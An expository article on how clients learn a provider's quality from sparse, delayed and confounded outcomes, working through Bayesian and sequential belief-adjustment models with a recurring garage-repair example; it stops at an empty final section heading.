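# How clients learn about provider quality from sparse, delayed and confounded feedback

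## The client's problem and the terms needed to describe it

A client is anyone who relies on work that somebody else does. A provider is whoever or whatever does that work, such as a mechanic, a law firm, a brand of medicine or an AI system. Clients want to choose providers by quality, meaning a provider's underlying chance of doing a job well, but they can see only how particular jobs turned out. The jobs are usually few, the results often come late, and causes other than the provider's quality may have affected them. Economists and psychologists have long asked how well people infer quality from such a record, and in particular whether they change their minds too slowly.

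A car owner uses the same garage twice a year. Good garages succeed on 80% of jobs and poor ones on 60%, where success means that the car runs properly afterwards. Unlike real car owners, she knows both figures, but she doesn't know which kind of garage hers is and has no reason to think either more likely. If she judges the garage by one year's record, that record will often mislead her, because there is a 36% chance that a good garage fails at least once in two visits and the same chance that a poor one doesn't fail at all.

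### What a purchase reveals

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restated a distinction from his 1970 article between search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying (the style of a dress), and experience qualities, which she can't (the taste of a brand of canned tuna). With experience qualities, the buyer's main power over the seller is her choice of whether to buy again. In Nelson's account, her best strategy is to try a fixed number of brands and then stay with the best.

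That strategy works for tuna because one tin is enough to reveal the taste. It works much less well for garages, because the result of one job doesn't reliably show how good a garage is. If the car owner tries one good garage and one poor garage, once each, their results will tie 56% of the time, leaving her unable to rank them, and the poor garage will come out ahead 12% of the time.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a further class, the credence good, which is a good or service whose quality the client may be unable to verify even after using it. Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that the term has since acquired two somewhat separate meanings. Some researchers use it for cases where the client doesn't know which service she needs. Others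 use it for products that are expensive to check even after purchase, such as food sold as organic. Both cases pose much the same problem for a client who is trying to learn, because using the product or service doesn't settle how good it was.

A leaking cooler shows why. In the example that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use, a mechanic can go wrong in three ways:

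- He replaces the whole cooler when a new gasket would have stopped the leak. This is overtreatment.
- He replaces the gasket when the cooler itself is broken, so that the leak stops for some days and may then return. This is undertreatment.
- He fits a gasket and bills for a cooler. This is overcharging.

After overtreatment, the owner's car doesn't leak, just as it wouldn't after honest work. The same is true of overcharging when the car needed only a gasket. Undertreatment is the only one of the three she can notice, but only late. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that, in general, a client can observe afterwards whether the problem is still there, but if it has gone, she can't tell whether she got the right treatment or more than she needed. She may not even know which treatment she got. Owners are often advised to ask for the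 old part back, but Kerschbamer and Sutter note that a mechanic can hand over a part from another car.

Researchers avoid this problem by establishing in advance what the client needs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment anyway. An ordinary patient doesn't know beforehand whether they need treatment, so accepting one dentist's recommendation and leaving with healthy teeth wouldn't help them distinguish those 50 dentists from the other 130. Economists have also recreated such markets in the laboratory, where they can record both what each client needed and what each client received.

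Most of this literature concerns honesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside differences in experts' hidden ability because they aren't specific to credence goods. The car owner's question is broader. A garage that succeeds on 60% of jobs may be dishonest, careless or poorly trained, and if she only wants to know whether her car will run, the reason hardly matters. But it does matter to her how much chance affects the result. Some models of credence goods assume that the right treatment always works, so a single failure proves that the provider gave the wrong one. Others, including Darby and Karni's, allow for the right treatment failing occasionally. The garage example fits the second kind of model, as does most work that people hire others to do.

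### Three defects of feedback

Tversky and Kahneman (1986) argued in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that people learn effectively from experience only when they get accurate and immediate feedback about which response suits which situation. They gave four reasons why managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack such feedback: outcomes come late and are hard to trace to one action; a variable environment makes the feedback unreliable; nobody learns what a different decision would have led to; and most important decisions are unique. The first reason combines delay with uncertainty about the cause, which are worth separating because either can occur without the other.

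Feedback is *sparse* when the client observes few outcomes per provider. Someone who locks herself out once in ten years and calls a locksmith learns within the hour, with little doubt, whether the locksmith opened the door, but she observes only that one outcome.

Feedback is *delayed* when outcomes become visible only long after the job, often after the client has had to choose again. Suppose a smallholder buys a hundred apple saplings from the same nursery every winter. When the first trees bear fruit, she will know for certain whether they are the variety on the label, and she will have a hundred results to go by. But this takes some years, and by then she will have placed several more orders.

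Feedback is *confounded* when outcomes depend on something besides the provider. A parent who pays for a maths tutor may see a test mark every Friday, so the feedback is frequent and prompt. But the mark also depends on how hard the test was, the schoolteacher, and whether the child did any work.

These problems also have different remedies. When feedback is sparse, a client can get more by pooling her experience with that of other clients, but pooling does not make delayed feedback arrive sooner. It only partly corrects for confounding, because luck averages out over many jobs but a lasting difference in the cases each provider receives does not. If one garage attracts old cars, a thousand honest reviews will still make it look worse than it is.

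Feedback on the garage's work is sparse, delayed and confounded, and the delay adds to the confounding. Kerschbamer and Sutter observe that if a law makes a garage liable for insufficient repairs, the liability period has to be long enough to catch a botched repair that holds for a few weeks. During that period the car may also break down for an unrelated reason, or because the driver neglected it. The car owner has the same problem. If she judges the garage on the day she collects the car, she misses repairs that fail later, but if she waits three months, she counts breakdowns that have nothing to do with the garage. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives a similar example from dentistry, in which a tooth that was sound at the last check-up may start to hurt, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

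Feedback is *selective* when it arrives only for some choices. This term covers the third item on Tversky and Kahneman's list. The car owner learns about the garage she uses but not the one across the road. If she leaves her garage after a bad month, she will never find out whether the month was a fluke.

### One update at the garage

To say how far a single outcome ought to move her, some arithmetic is necessary. The owner begins with a *prior*, her belief before the outcome, and ends with a *posterior*, her belief after it. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

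$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{outcome})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{outcome})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})}\times\frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{poor})}$$

The left side is the posterior odds that the garage is good. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the outcome if the garage is good divided by its probability if the garage is poor. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

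The owner's prior odds are even, or 1. A success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, so after one successful job her odds are 4 to 3 and her probability that the garage is good is about 57%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, which takes her to odds of 1 to 2 and a probability of about 33%. The failure moves her more than twice as far, without any bias against bad news, because it is stronger evidence. Failures are twice as common at poor garages as at good ones, while successes are only a third more common at good garages than at poor ones. From even odds she should expect a success 70% of the time and a failure 30% of the time, so the weighted average of her two possible updated probabilities is still 50%. If a client can predict, before seeing the results, that her probability will rise or fall on average, she is making a mistake.

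A client learns from an outcome by comparing how probable it is under each of the two hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the central idea of Bayesian support as evidence favouring one hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An outcome that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the client's belief. Car repair, a credence good, is an example. Brake shoes work just as well if a mechanic changes them too early as if he changes them on time. If the owner sees only that her brakes work, her belief about whether her garage does unnecessary work should be the same after a hundred jobs as before the first.

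Each defect of feedback affects the formula differently. Sparse feedback means fewer likelihood ratios to multiply together. Delay doesn't change the ratio if nothing else happens to the car in the meantime, but the owner can't use the feedback until it arrives. Confounding moves the ratio towards 1. Suppose that in half of all jobs something other than the garage settles the result, and that those jobs turn out well 70% of the time whoever does them. Good garages' jobs then turn out well 75% of the time, and poor garages' jobs 65%. A success multiplies the odds that the garage is good by 15/13 instead of 4/3, so the owner should raise that probability from 50% to about 54% instead of 57%.

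### What "too slowly" could mean

A researcher who wants to compare the owner with this arithmetic has to decide what to measure. The owner's actual belief is in her head. Her reported belief is the number she gives when asked, or the stars she leaves on a website, and she may round it, or inflate it because the mechanic was kind. Her choice of provider is where she goes the next time the car needs work. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge medical decisions or money gambles made by someone else. Participants rated the quality of the thinking, the decision maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. All of these ratings were higher when the outcome had been favourable. The different measures shifted in the same direction in that experiment, but they may not always do so.

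Choice in particular can be a poor guide to how a client's beliefs have changed. After one failure, the owner's probability that her garage is good has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the chance that her next repair succeeds has fallen only from 70% to about 67%. If the alternative is an unknown garage that has even odds of being good and is twenty minutes further away, she may sensibly stay where she is, and someone who studied only her custom would wrongly conclude that she had learned nothing. If that garage were instead next door and charged the same price, the same small change would be reason enough to switch, and she would look fickle.

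Even if we could measure beliefs perfectly, the claim that people update slowly would need a standard of comparison. The usual standard is the *Bayesian benchmark*, the belief that Bayes' rule yields from a stated prior, a stated model of how outcomes arise, and the outcomes seen. *Conservatism* is updating in the right direction but less than the benchmark, and *overreaction* is updating more. Changing any of the three inputs can change the benchmark. Suppose the owner had started out 90% sure that her garage was good, perhaps because a friend who repairs cars recommended it. One failure should then lower her belief only to about 82%, half the drop of the owner who began at 50%. She has applied the same rule to the same event, though an onlooker might call her stubborn. With garages this similar, an owner who starts at 50% needs more than a decade of twice-yearly visits to become confident,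 so years of indecision are not in themselves a sign of poor reasoning.

The model of how outcomes arise causes more trouble in practice, because clients and researchers may not share one. Suppose an owner moves from 50% to 54% after a success. If garages alone determine results, she is conservative, having moved only a little over half as far as she should have. If half of all results have nothing to do with the garage, she is almost exactly right. Now suppose her battery dies because she left the headlights on, and she blames the garage and drops to 33%. A real failure by the garage would justify a drop of that size, so a measure of how fast she updates would not detect her error. The error is *misattribution*, crediting or blaming the provider for what another cause produced. If she keeps making it, updating faster will only lead her to the wrong conclusion sooner.

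## How fast an ideal Bayesian client would learn

One successful job raises the car owner's confidence that the garage is good from 50% to 57%. We can calculate when a perfect reasoner in her place would become confident if we assume that the garage's quality never changes and that she knows the success rates of good and poor garages. If quality does change, as it occasionally does for the product in *Social Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2020), old outcomes become less informative, and the models in the next section fit better.

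### Thirty-two jobs

Each job multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio. If she starts from even odds, then after $k$ successes and $f$ failures, in any order, her odds that the garage is good are

$$\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{f}$$

Suppose the client considers herself confident at odds of 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The fastest way to reach those odds is through eleven successes in a row, which takes five and a half years at two jobs a year. A good garage has only a 9% chance of producing that streak, and each failure cancels the evidence from more than two successes.

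To find out how long she should expect to take, it helps to use logarithms, because the evidence from separate jobs then adds up instead of multiplying. A success adds 0.288 to the logarithm of her odds and a failure subtracts 0.693. A good garage succeeds on 80% of jobs, so the *expected log likelihood ratio* per outcome is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.092$$

The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so at 0.092 per job, an owner with a good garage needs about 32 jobs on average, or 16 years, to reach odds of 19 to 1 in its favor. (The exact average is a job or two higher, because the last success usually pushes the odds slightly past 19 to 1.) If the garage is poor, evidence builds up a little faster, at 0.105 per job, and she needs about 28 jobs to reach 19 to 1 against it.

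Individual owners will vary a lot around these averages. If 26 of an owner's first 32 jobs succeed, her odds are 28 to 1. If 25 succeed, they are about 10 to 1. Two owners who reason equally well and use equally good garages may become confident many years apart.

A better way of analyzing the record wouldn't help much. An owner who decides as soon as the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction is running a sequential probability ratio test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. With a good garage, she would need about 30 jobs and would be wrong about 5% of the time. If she fixed the number of jobs in advance, she would need more than 50 for the same accuracy.

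The expected log likelihood ratio, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, governs learning from other people's experience too. In *Learning from Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) modelled Bayesian customers who read earlier buyers' reviews of a product of high or low quality. They proved that the customers' speed of learning depends on the divergence between the reviews that each quality would produce. Reviews may arrive much faster than a single owner's repairs, but each one still provides only limited evidence.

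How much evidence an outcome provides depends heavily on how much the providers differ in quality. If good garages succeeded on 95% of jobs and poor ones still succeeded on 60%, the client would need nine or ten jobs on average to tell which kind a garage was.

### When luck settles half the jobs

In the noisier version of the problem, where luck settles half of all jobs, good garages appear to succeed on 75% of jobs and poor ones on 65%. The expected log likelihood ratio becomes

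$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.65}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.35}\approx 0.023$$

At that rate, an owner with a good garage needs about 127 jobs to reach odds of 19 to 1. That would take about 63 years, longer than most people drive.

When luck decides the outcome of half the jobs, the client needs to see four times as many. If she knew which jobs those were, she could ignore them and would need only twice as many. Because she doesn't know, she has to discount every success and failure, which doubles the number again. As a rough rule, halving the gap between two providers' success rates cuts the information in each outcome to a quarter.

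| What settles the outcomes | Expected log likelihood ratio per job | Average jobs to reach 19 to 1 | Years at two jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garage's quality alone | 0.092 | 32 | 16 |
| Luck in half the jobs, and the owner knows which | 0.046 | 64 | 32 |
| Luck in half the jobs, and the owner doesn't know which | 0.023 | 127 | 63 |

The middle row suggests that an owner can gain a lot from finding out why a repair failed. An independent mechanic who could reliably tell her which breakdowns and successes had nothing to do with the garage would save her about thirty years.

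### Jobs that haven't failed yet

So far the owner has learnt each result at once. Suppose instead that a bad repair can take up to two years to fail, and that failures spread evenly over that time. A good garage's repairs still fail 20% of the time in total, so 10% fail in the first year. For a poor garage the figures are 40% and 20%. A repair that has held for a year therefore has a likelihood ratio of

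$$\frac{0.9}{0.8}=1.125$$

and one that has held for the full two years has a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, the same as an ordinary success. The owner should go from 50% to about 53% after one quiet year and to 57% after two. A failure, by contrast, has a ratio of 1/2 whenever it happens. Bad news arrives all at once and good news builds up gradually, so an owner whose confidence drops suddenly and recovers slowly may be doing exactly what she should.

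Clients can easily go wrong here by counting only the jobs whose results are final. Imagine a taxi firm that sends a hundred cars to a garage in the same week. The garage is good, and a year later ten repairs have failed, as one would expect. No repair has yet lasted two years, so the only final results are the ten failures. A manager who counted only those would multiply his odds by 1/2 ten times and conclude, at more than 1,000 to 1, that the garage was poor. If he also counts the ninety repairs that have held for a year, the calculation becomes

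$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\times(1.125)^{90}\approx 39$$

Starting from even odds, he should be 39 to 1 confident that the garage is good.

Treating every repair that hasn't failed as a success is just as dangerous. At a poor garage, twenty of the hundred repairs would typically have failed after a year. If the manager counted the other eighty as full successes, he would put the odds that the garage is good at more than 9,000 to 1, when the correct odds are about 85 to 1 that it is poor. In both cases he has plenty of data and does the arithmetic of Bayes' rule correctly, but he misjudges what he can infer from a repair that hasn't failed yet.

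If the owner handles unfinished jobs properly, delay slows her learning much less than noise does. Every result becomes final within two years, so delay can add at most two years to the 16 she already needed. Delay matters more to a client who has to choose again soon, such as the smallholder who buys saplings every winter.

The owner needs to know when failures tend to occur. If every bad repair lasts through the first year and fails in the second, a first year without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she learns nothing from it. If good garages' failures all come in the first year and poor garages' all come in the second, a first year without a failure is mild evidence against the garage.

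### Garages of every quality

Real garages don't come in two kinds. A more realistic model lets quality, $q$, be any number between 0 and 1 and describes the owner's prior with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over that range. Two numbers determine the curve. One is the prior mean, $m$, which is the success rate she expects from a garage she knows nothing about. The other is the *prior strength*, $s$, the number of imagined past outcomes to which her prior belief is equivalent. The curve is proportional to

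$$q^{\,sm-1}(1-q)^{\,s(1-m)-1}$$

If $k$ of her $n$ jobs succeed, the probability of that record is proportional to $q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which simply adds the exponents. The result is another beta curve, with the real successes and failures added to the imagined ones, and its mean is

$$\text{posterior mean}=\frac{sm+k}{s+n}$$

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. To update the estimated success rate, the owner multiplies the prior mean by the prior strength, adds the number of successes, and divides the total by the prior strength plus the number of outcomes.

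The prior strength $s$ should reflect how much garages differ, not just how stubborn the owner is, because the standard deviation of quality in the beta model is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(s+1)}$. If half of all garages succeed on 80% of jobs and half on 60%, the mean $m$ is 70% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. A beta prior with the same mean and spread has a strength of 20. With that prior, the owner expects the next job to succeed with probability 15/21, or about 71%, after one success, and 14/21, or about 67%, after one failure. The two-type model gives the same predictions after one job, but the models differ over longer records. Twenty successes in a row would raise the beta owner's expectation to 85%, whereas an owner who believes in only two kinds of garage can never expect more than 80%.

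Suppose that 16 of the first 20 jobs succeed. The posterior mean is 30/40, or 75%, halfway between the 70% she expected of garages in general and the 80% hers has achieved. Her garage's own record therefore takes ten years to count for as much as what she knew before her first visit. If garages differed half as much, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the right prior strength would be about 83, and she would need more than forty years to reach that point. An owner may therefore hardly react to her own experience because the garages in her town are much alike.

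Health researchers use the same model to measure how well a short record distinguishes one doctor from another. John L. Adams's *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a RAND tutorial, defines *reliability* as the share of the variation in measured performance due to real differences between providers. In the beta-binomial model, the average reliability is about $n/(s+n)$, which is also the weight a Bayesian client gives a provider's record. Adams simulated 1,000 doctors whose true pass rates came from a beta distribution with a strength of 10, and gave each doctor ten pass-or-fail outcomes. The average reliability was 0.51, close to the formula's value of 0.5.

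By this measure, one year's record at the garage has a reliability of 2/22, or 9%. Adams also calculated the error rates of a scheme that labels the top-scoring quarter of doctors as high performers. When reliability is 10%, the scheme misses 61% of the doctors who truly belong in the top quarter and wrongly includes 20% of the others. Even at a reliability of 90%, which Adams gives as psychologists' rule of thumb for judging individuals, it misses 16% of the doctors who belong there. The owner would need 180 jobs at one garage to reach 90%.

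Large organisations with professional analysts face the same difficulty. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) studied scores meant to show which doctors were cheaper, and found reliabilities below 0.70 for 59% of doctors. Median reliability varied by specialty, from 0.05 in vascular surgery to 0.79 in gastroenterology. The study estimated that an insurer would misclassify 22% of doctors if it labelled the quarter with the lowest cost scores "lower cost". These figures are for cost and don't apply directly to quality, but *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems* (Adams and Paddock, 2016) applied the beta-binomial model to quality scores for 23,085 doctors.

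Reliability depends on how much the providers differ as well as on the measure. The RAND tutorial gives the example of a measure that 95% of cases pass. If the doctors' true pass rates are close enough, they can't be distinguished even with large samples. A client in a market where nearly everyone is competent may never find out who is best, though she also has less to lose by not knowing.

### Causes that never average out

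In everything up to this point, enough jobs would eventually have settled the question. That stops being true when the other cause is the same every time. Suppose the owner records how many months her car runs without trouble after each service, compared with the average car. Write the result of service $t$ as

$$y_t=g+c+e_t$$

where $g$ is the effect of the garage, $c$ is the effect of her particular car, and $e_t$ is luck, which varies from one service to the next. She has no reason to expect either the garage or the car to be better than average, and she thinks the two effects vary equally and independently. Give each a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$, and let luck be normal with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ services, her remaining variance about the garage is

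$$v-\frac{v^2}{2v+\sigma^2/n}$$

As $n$ grows, $\sigma^2/n$ shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches $v/2$, so even unlimited data would remove only half of her initial variance about the garage.

She can learn the sum $g+c$ as accurately as she likes. Suppose the car runs six months longer than average. The garage may have added six months and the car none, or each may have added three, or the garage may have added nine and the car taken away three. All these combinations would produce the same results, so no number of services at the same garage can help her choose between them. Statisticians say that the garage's effect is *not identified*. Her best estimate is that the garage added three of the six months, but only because she assumed that garages and cars vary equally. If she had assumed that garages' effects had three times the variance of cars', she would have credited the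 garage with four and a half months, from the same evidence and by equally sound reasoning.

If she credits the garage with all six months, she will expect to lose six months by switching to an average garage. Under the equal-variance model, she should expect to lose only three. She will never discover the mistake by staying, because her predictions about her own car at her own garage will be accurate.

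She can learn more by changing either the garage or the car. If she takes the same car to another garage for long enough, the car's effect cancels out of the comparison and she learns the difference between the garages, which is all she needs to choose between them. Sending several cars to the first garage would also help, unless they were all unusually robust or all unusually fragile. Institutions that judge providers from records alone often can't arrange either comparison. The RAND tutorial warns that even a highly reliable score may not show whether doctors differ or merely have different kinds of patients.

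Two perfectly rational owners who started with different assumptions about garages and cars would disagree about the garage for ever. This contradicts a common view of Bayesian learning, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1954. On that view, a person who gives some probability to the truth will eventually find it if the evidence is informative, so two people who see the same evidence will eventually agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a small change in the assumptions can prevent this agreement.

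Their main example can be applied to garages. Ana and Ben read the same endless series of reviews. Ana starts with a probability of 1/3 that the garage is good, and Ben with 2/3. Ana is almost certain that good garages get favourable reviews about 80% of the time and poor ones about 20%. Ben is almost certain that the figures are about 78% and 22%. Each allows a tiny probability that the reviews are unrelated to quality, perhaps because they are fake, in which case any percentage is possible. If 80% of the reviews are favourable, Ana concludes that the garage is good. Ben expected 78% or 22% from honest reviews, so he decides that these are worthless and stays at 2/3. If the figure is 78%, Ben becomes convinced that the garage is good and Ana stays at 1/3. If it matches neither person's figures, as with 50%, both keep their starting probabilities. Whatever the percentage, they end up at least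 1/3 apart.

Before they start reading reviews, Ana and Ben are also each nearly certain that they will learn the truth themselves and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every standard model in which people eventually agree, some vanishingly small amount of doubt about the evidence is enough to keep them apart. Ana and Ben will still agree about what percentage of future reviews will be favourable, but they will disagree about what that percentage implies about the provider's quality.

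Under the theorem, whether small doubts have this effect depends on how they are distributed. People still come to agree if the probability they give to surprising percentages falls off steeply, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. The paper also shows that people with only slight doubts can come close to agreeing, and stay close for a long time, before they drift apart. I don't expect this exact mechanism to matter for most clients, because it would take more than a thousand reviews to tell 78% from 80% with any confidence. A lasting cause like the owner's car is much more likely to affect a client, because it can distort her conclusions from the first few services.

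### Which slowness is correct

After 16 successes in 20 jobs, an owner should put the probability that her garage is good at 86% if the garage alone determines the results, but only at 72% if luck determines half of them. She should also be cautious if several of the repairs are too recent to count fully as successes, or if she suspects that her car would have run well anywhere. But she can't justify staying at 50% if she knows that the outcomes carry some information about the garage and the record favours it. Reaching 86% when half the results are luck would make her look like a faster learner, but it would also be unjustified.

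All these conclusions assume knowledge of how outcomes arise that an actual client usually lacks. Nobody tells her the success rates of good and poor garages, or how often luck affects the result. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey, calls a person's belief "dogmatic" when she is certain how the evidence comes about, and the owner in most of these calculations is dogmatic in that sense. Even the customers in *Learning from Reviews* need a great deal of background knowledge. When a product's reviews are poor, most of its buyers are people already inclined to like it, so later reviews come from a favourable audience. The model's customers can correct for this if they see the full history of reviews, but only because they know how tastes vary in the population.

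The objection is a good reason to distrust any single benchmark, but a client who is unsure how outcomes arise can still use Bayes' rule by giving each possibility a probability and updating those probabilities too. If the owner thinks that the clean and noisy versions of the garage problem are equally likely, one success should take her from 50% to about 55%, between the 57% for the clean version and the 54% for the noisy one. As more outcomes arrive, she will gradually learn something about the noise as well as the garage.

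This kind of updating can look irrational from outside. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president deciding on a promotion who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in it by the candidate impress her, and five impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. A client who becomes less impressed as a garage's perfect reviews pile up may be reasoning the same way.

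Real clients are hard to judge against an ideal Bayesian because almost any degree of slowness is consistent with Bayesian learning if the client's prior beliefs are odd enough. An experimenter can largely avoid this problem by telling participants the success rates and checking that they have understood. A field researcher who attributes a client's slowness to her prior beliefs has to show that she could reasonably have held them, given what she knew about garages, cars and luck.

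## Models that adjust a belief one outcome at a time

An ideal Bayesian car owner has to know how often good and poor garages succeed and how often luck affects the result. An ordinary owner probably just has a rough opinion of her garage and moves it up or down after each job. A *sequential adjustment model* describes this habit by treating her current opinion as an anchor, which she adjusts after each new outcome. She doesn't need to remember past jobs, only her current opinion. Under some conditions this shortcut gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, but under others her opinion changes too slowly or too quickly, or stays wrong permanently.

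### Hogarth and Einhorn's model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published one of the most prominent of these models, the belief-adjustment model, in *Cognitive Psychology*, in 1992. As White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) set it out in *The cost of asking*, its main equation is

$$S_k=S_{k-1}+w_k\,[\,s(x_k)-R\,]$$

Here $S_k$ is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, after the $k$-th piece of evidence. The term $s(x_k)$ is the value she gives that evidence, $R$ is the reference point she compares it with, and $w_k$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

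The reference point depends on what she is trying to do. In *evaluation mode* she asks whether each outcome counts for or against a claim, such as "this garage is good". Evidence then runs from −1 to +1 and the reference point is zero, so she simply adds something for good news and subtracts something for bad. In *estimation mode* she asks what level each outcome suggests, as when she scores a garage out of 100. The reference point is then her current belief, and the equation turns into a weighted average of the old belief and the new evidence:

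$$S_k=(1-w_k)\,S_{k-1}+w_k\,s(x_k)$$

Mildly good news can raise a rating in evaluation mode but lower it in estimation mode. Suppose an owner rates her garage at 0.9 and the next job is decent but unremarkable, worth about 0.7. Her rating goes up in evaluation mode because the job counts in the garage's favour, but goes down in estimation mode because 0.7 is less than 0.9.

The weight depends on the current belief. It is $w_k=\alpha S_{k-1}$ when the evidence is at or below the reference point, and $w_k=\beta(1-S_{k-1})$ when it is above. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good news respectively. Bad news therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a thoroughly bad outcome in evaluation mode lowers a car owner's belief in a garage by 18 points when that belief stands at 90%, but by only 6 points when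 it stands at 30%. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

### The delta rule

A simpler model, the *delta rule*, moves the belief a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

$$\text{new belief}=\text{old belief}+\lambda\,(\text{outcome}-\text{old belief})$$

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the fraction $\lambda$ is the *learning rate*. Psychologists often call this update the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a 1972 model of how animals learn to associate a signal with food or a shock.

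In evaluation mode, Hogarth and Einhorn's model is a delta rule with two learning rates. Give every success the value $u$ and every failure the value $-v$. Substituting the weights into the main equation gives

$$\text{success: } S+\beta u\,(1-S)\qquad\qquad \text{failure: } S+\alpha v\,(0-S)$$

In the first expression, the belief moves a fraction $\beta u$ of the way to 1, and in the second, it moves a fraction $\alpha v$ of the way to 0. These fractions are equal only if the person's sensitivities and evidence values happen to give $\beta u = \alpha v$.

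In estimation mode, the learning rate depends on the current belief $S$. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a success raises the belief by $\beta(1-S)^2$ and a failure lowers it by $\alpha S^2$. The owner therefore closes a larger fraction of the gap between her belief and the outcome when the outcome surprises her more.

Unequal rates can lead a client to learn the wrong thing, however many jobs she sees. Suppose an owner wants to estimate her garage's success rate, $q$, and uses a rate of $\lambda_+$ for successes and $\lambda_-$ for failures. Her belief stops drifting when the average push upwards equals the average push downwards, which happens at

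$$\frac{q\lambda_+}{q\lambda_++(1-q)\lambda_-}$$

If a client moves her estimate of a garage's success rate 10% of the way toward 100% after each success and 20% of the way toward 0% after each failure, her estimate for a garage that succeeds on 80% of jobs will hover around 67%. More visits won't correct this underestimate.

Unequal learning rates can also be correct. Suppose an owner is judging which of two kinds of garage hers is. As calculated earlier, her belief that it is the better kind should go from 50% to 57% after a success and from 50% to 33% after a failure. Under the delta rule, that means closing a seventh of the gap after the success and a third after the failure. A researcher who fits separate learning rates to her answers therefore has to know which question she was answering before calling her biased against bad news.

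### When order matters

An *order effect* is a difference in final belief caused only by the order in which the same evidence arrived. It is called *recency* when later evidence counts for more and *primacy* when earlier evidence does.

In evaluation mode, if the owner sees one success and one failure, the delta rule makes her final belief higher by $\lambda_+\lambda_-$ when the success comes last than when the failure does. With both rates at 0.2, the difference is 4 percentage points, whatever her starting belief. Each rate is a sensitivity multiplied by an evidence value, so the difference grows as the good news gets better and the bad news gets worse. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this pattern in an experiment.

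The order effect disappears if all the evidence points the same way. Each success multiplies the owner's remaining doubt, $1-S$, by one minus the learning rate, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) uses the model to make the same prediction about auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as they collect evidence piece by piece.

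In estimation mode, the order of two jobs can affect the owner's final belief even when both are better than she originally expected. Suppose the jobs are worth 0.7 and 0.9, she starts at 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. She ends at 0.72 if the better job comes last and at 0.70 if it comes first.

The model also separates *step-by-step* judgments, which a person makes after every piece of evidence, from *end-of-sequence* judgments, which she makes at the end. For an end-of-sequence judgment, she combines all the evidence into one impression and adjusts her belief only once. White and colleagues note that Hogarth and Einhorn associated recency with step-by-step judgment and with complex tasks, and primacy with end-of-sequence judgment. Primacy can arise when the first item serves as the anchor and the person combines all the others into a single adjustment.

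| How the person judges | Evidence | Order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, evaluation mode | Mixed | Recency |
| Step by step, evaluation mode | All good or all bad | None |
| Step by step, estimation mode | Mixed | Recency |
| Step by step, estimation mode | All good, but of unequal strength | Slight recency |
| End of sequence, simple material | Mixed | Primacy can appear |
| End of sequence, complex material | Mixed | Recency more likely |
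| Step by step, with sensitivity that falls fast enough over a long series | Mixed | Primacy |

It isn't obvious whether real clients update their beliefs after each outcome or form a judgement only when asked. Many car owners keep no running score for their garage and think about its quality only when a neighbour asks for a recommendation. But Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, points out that people often update as they go even when a researcher asks only for a final answer. The children in her study showed recency when they answered after each item but not when they answered once at the end, so response mode can still affect judgements.

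Asking for a judgment may also change later judgments. White and colleagues studied surveys in 84 organisations and found that rating one item pushed people's rating of the next further in the opposite direction. A website that asks for a star rating after every repair might therefore affect the opinions it collects. Hogarth and Einhorn's model can accommodate the finding, but White and colleagues had to choose several assumptions to make it fit, and they regard the model's many parameters as a disadvantage. An earlier formulation of the model predicted no effect.

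### Six jobs in two orders

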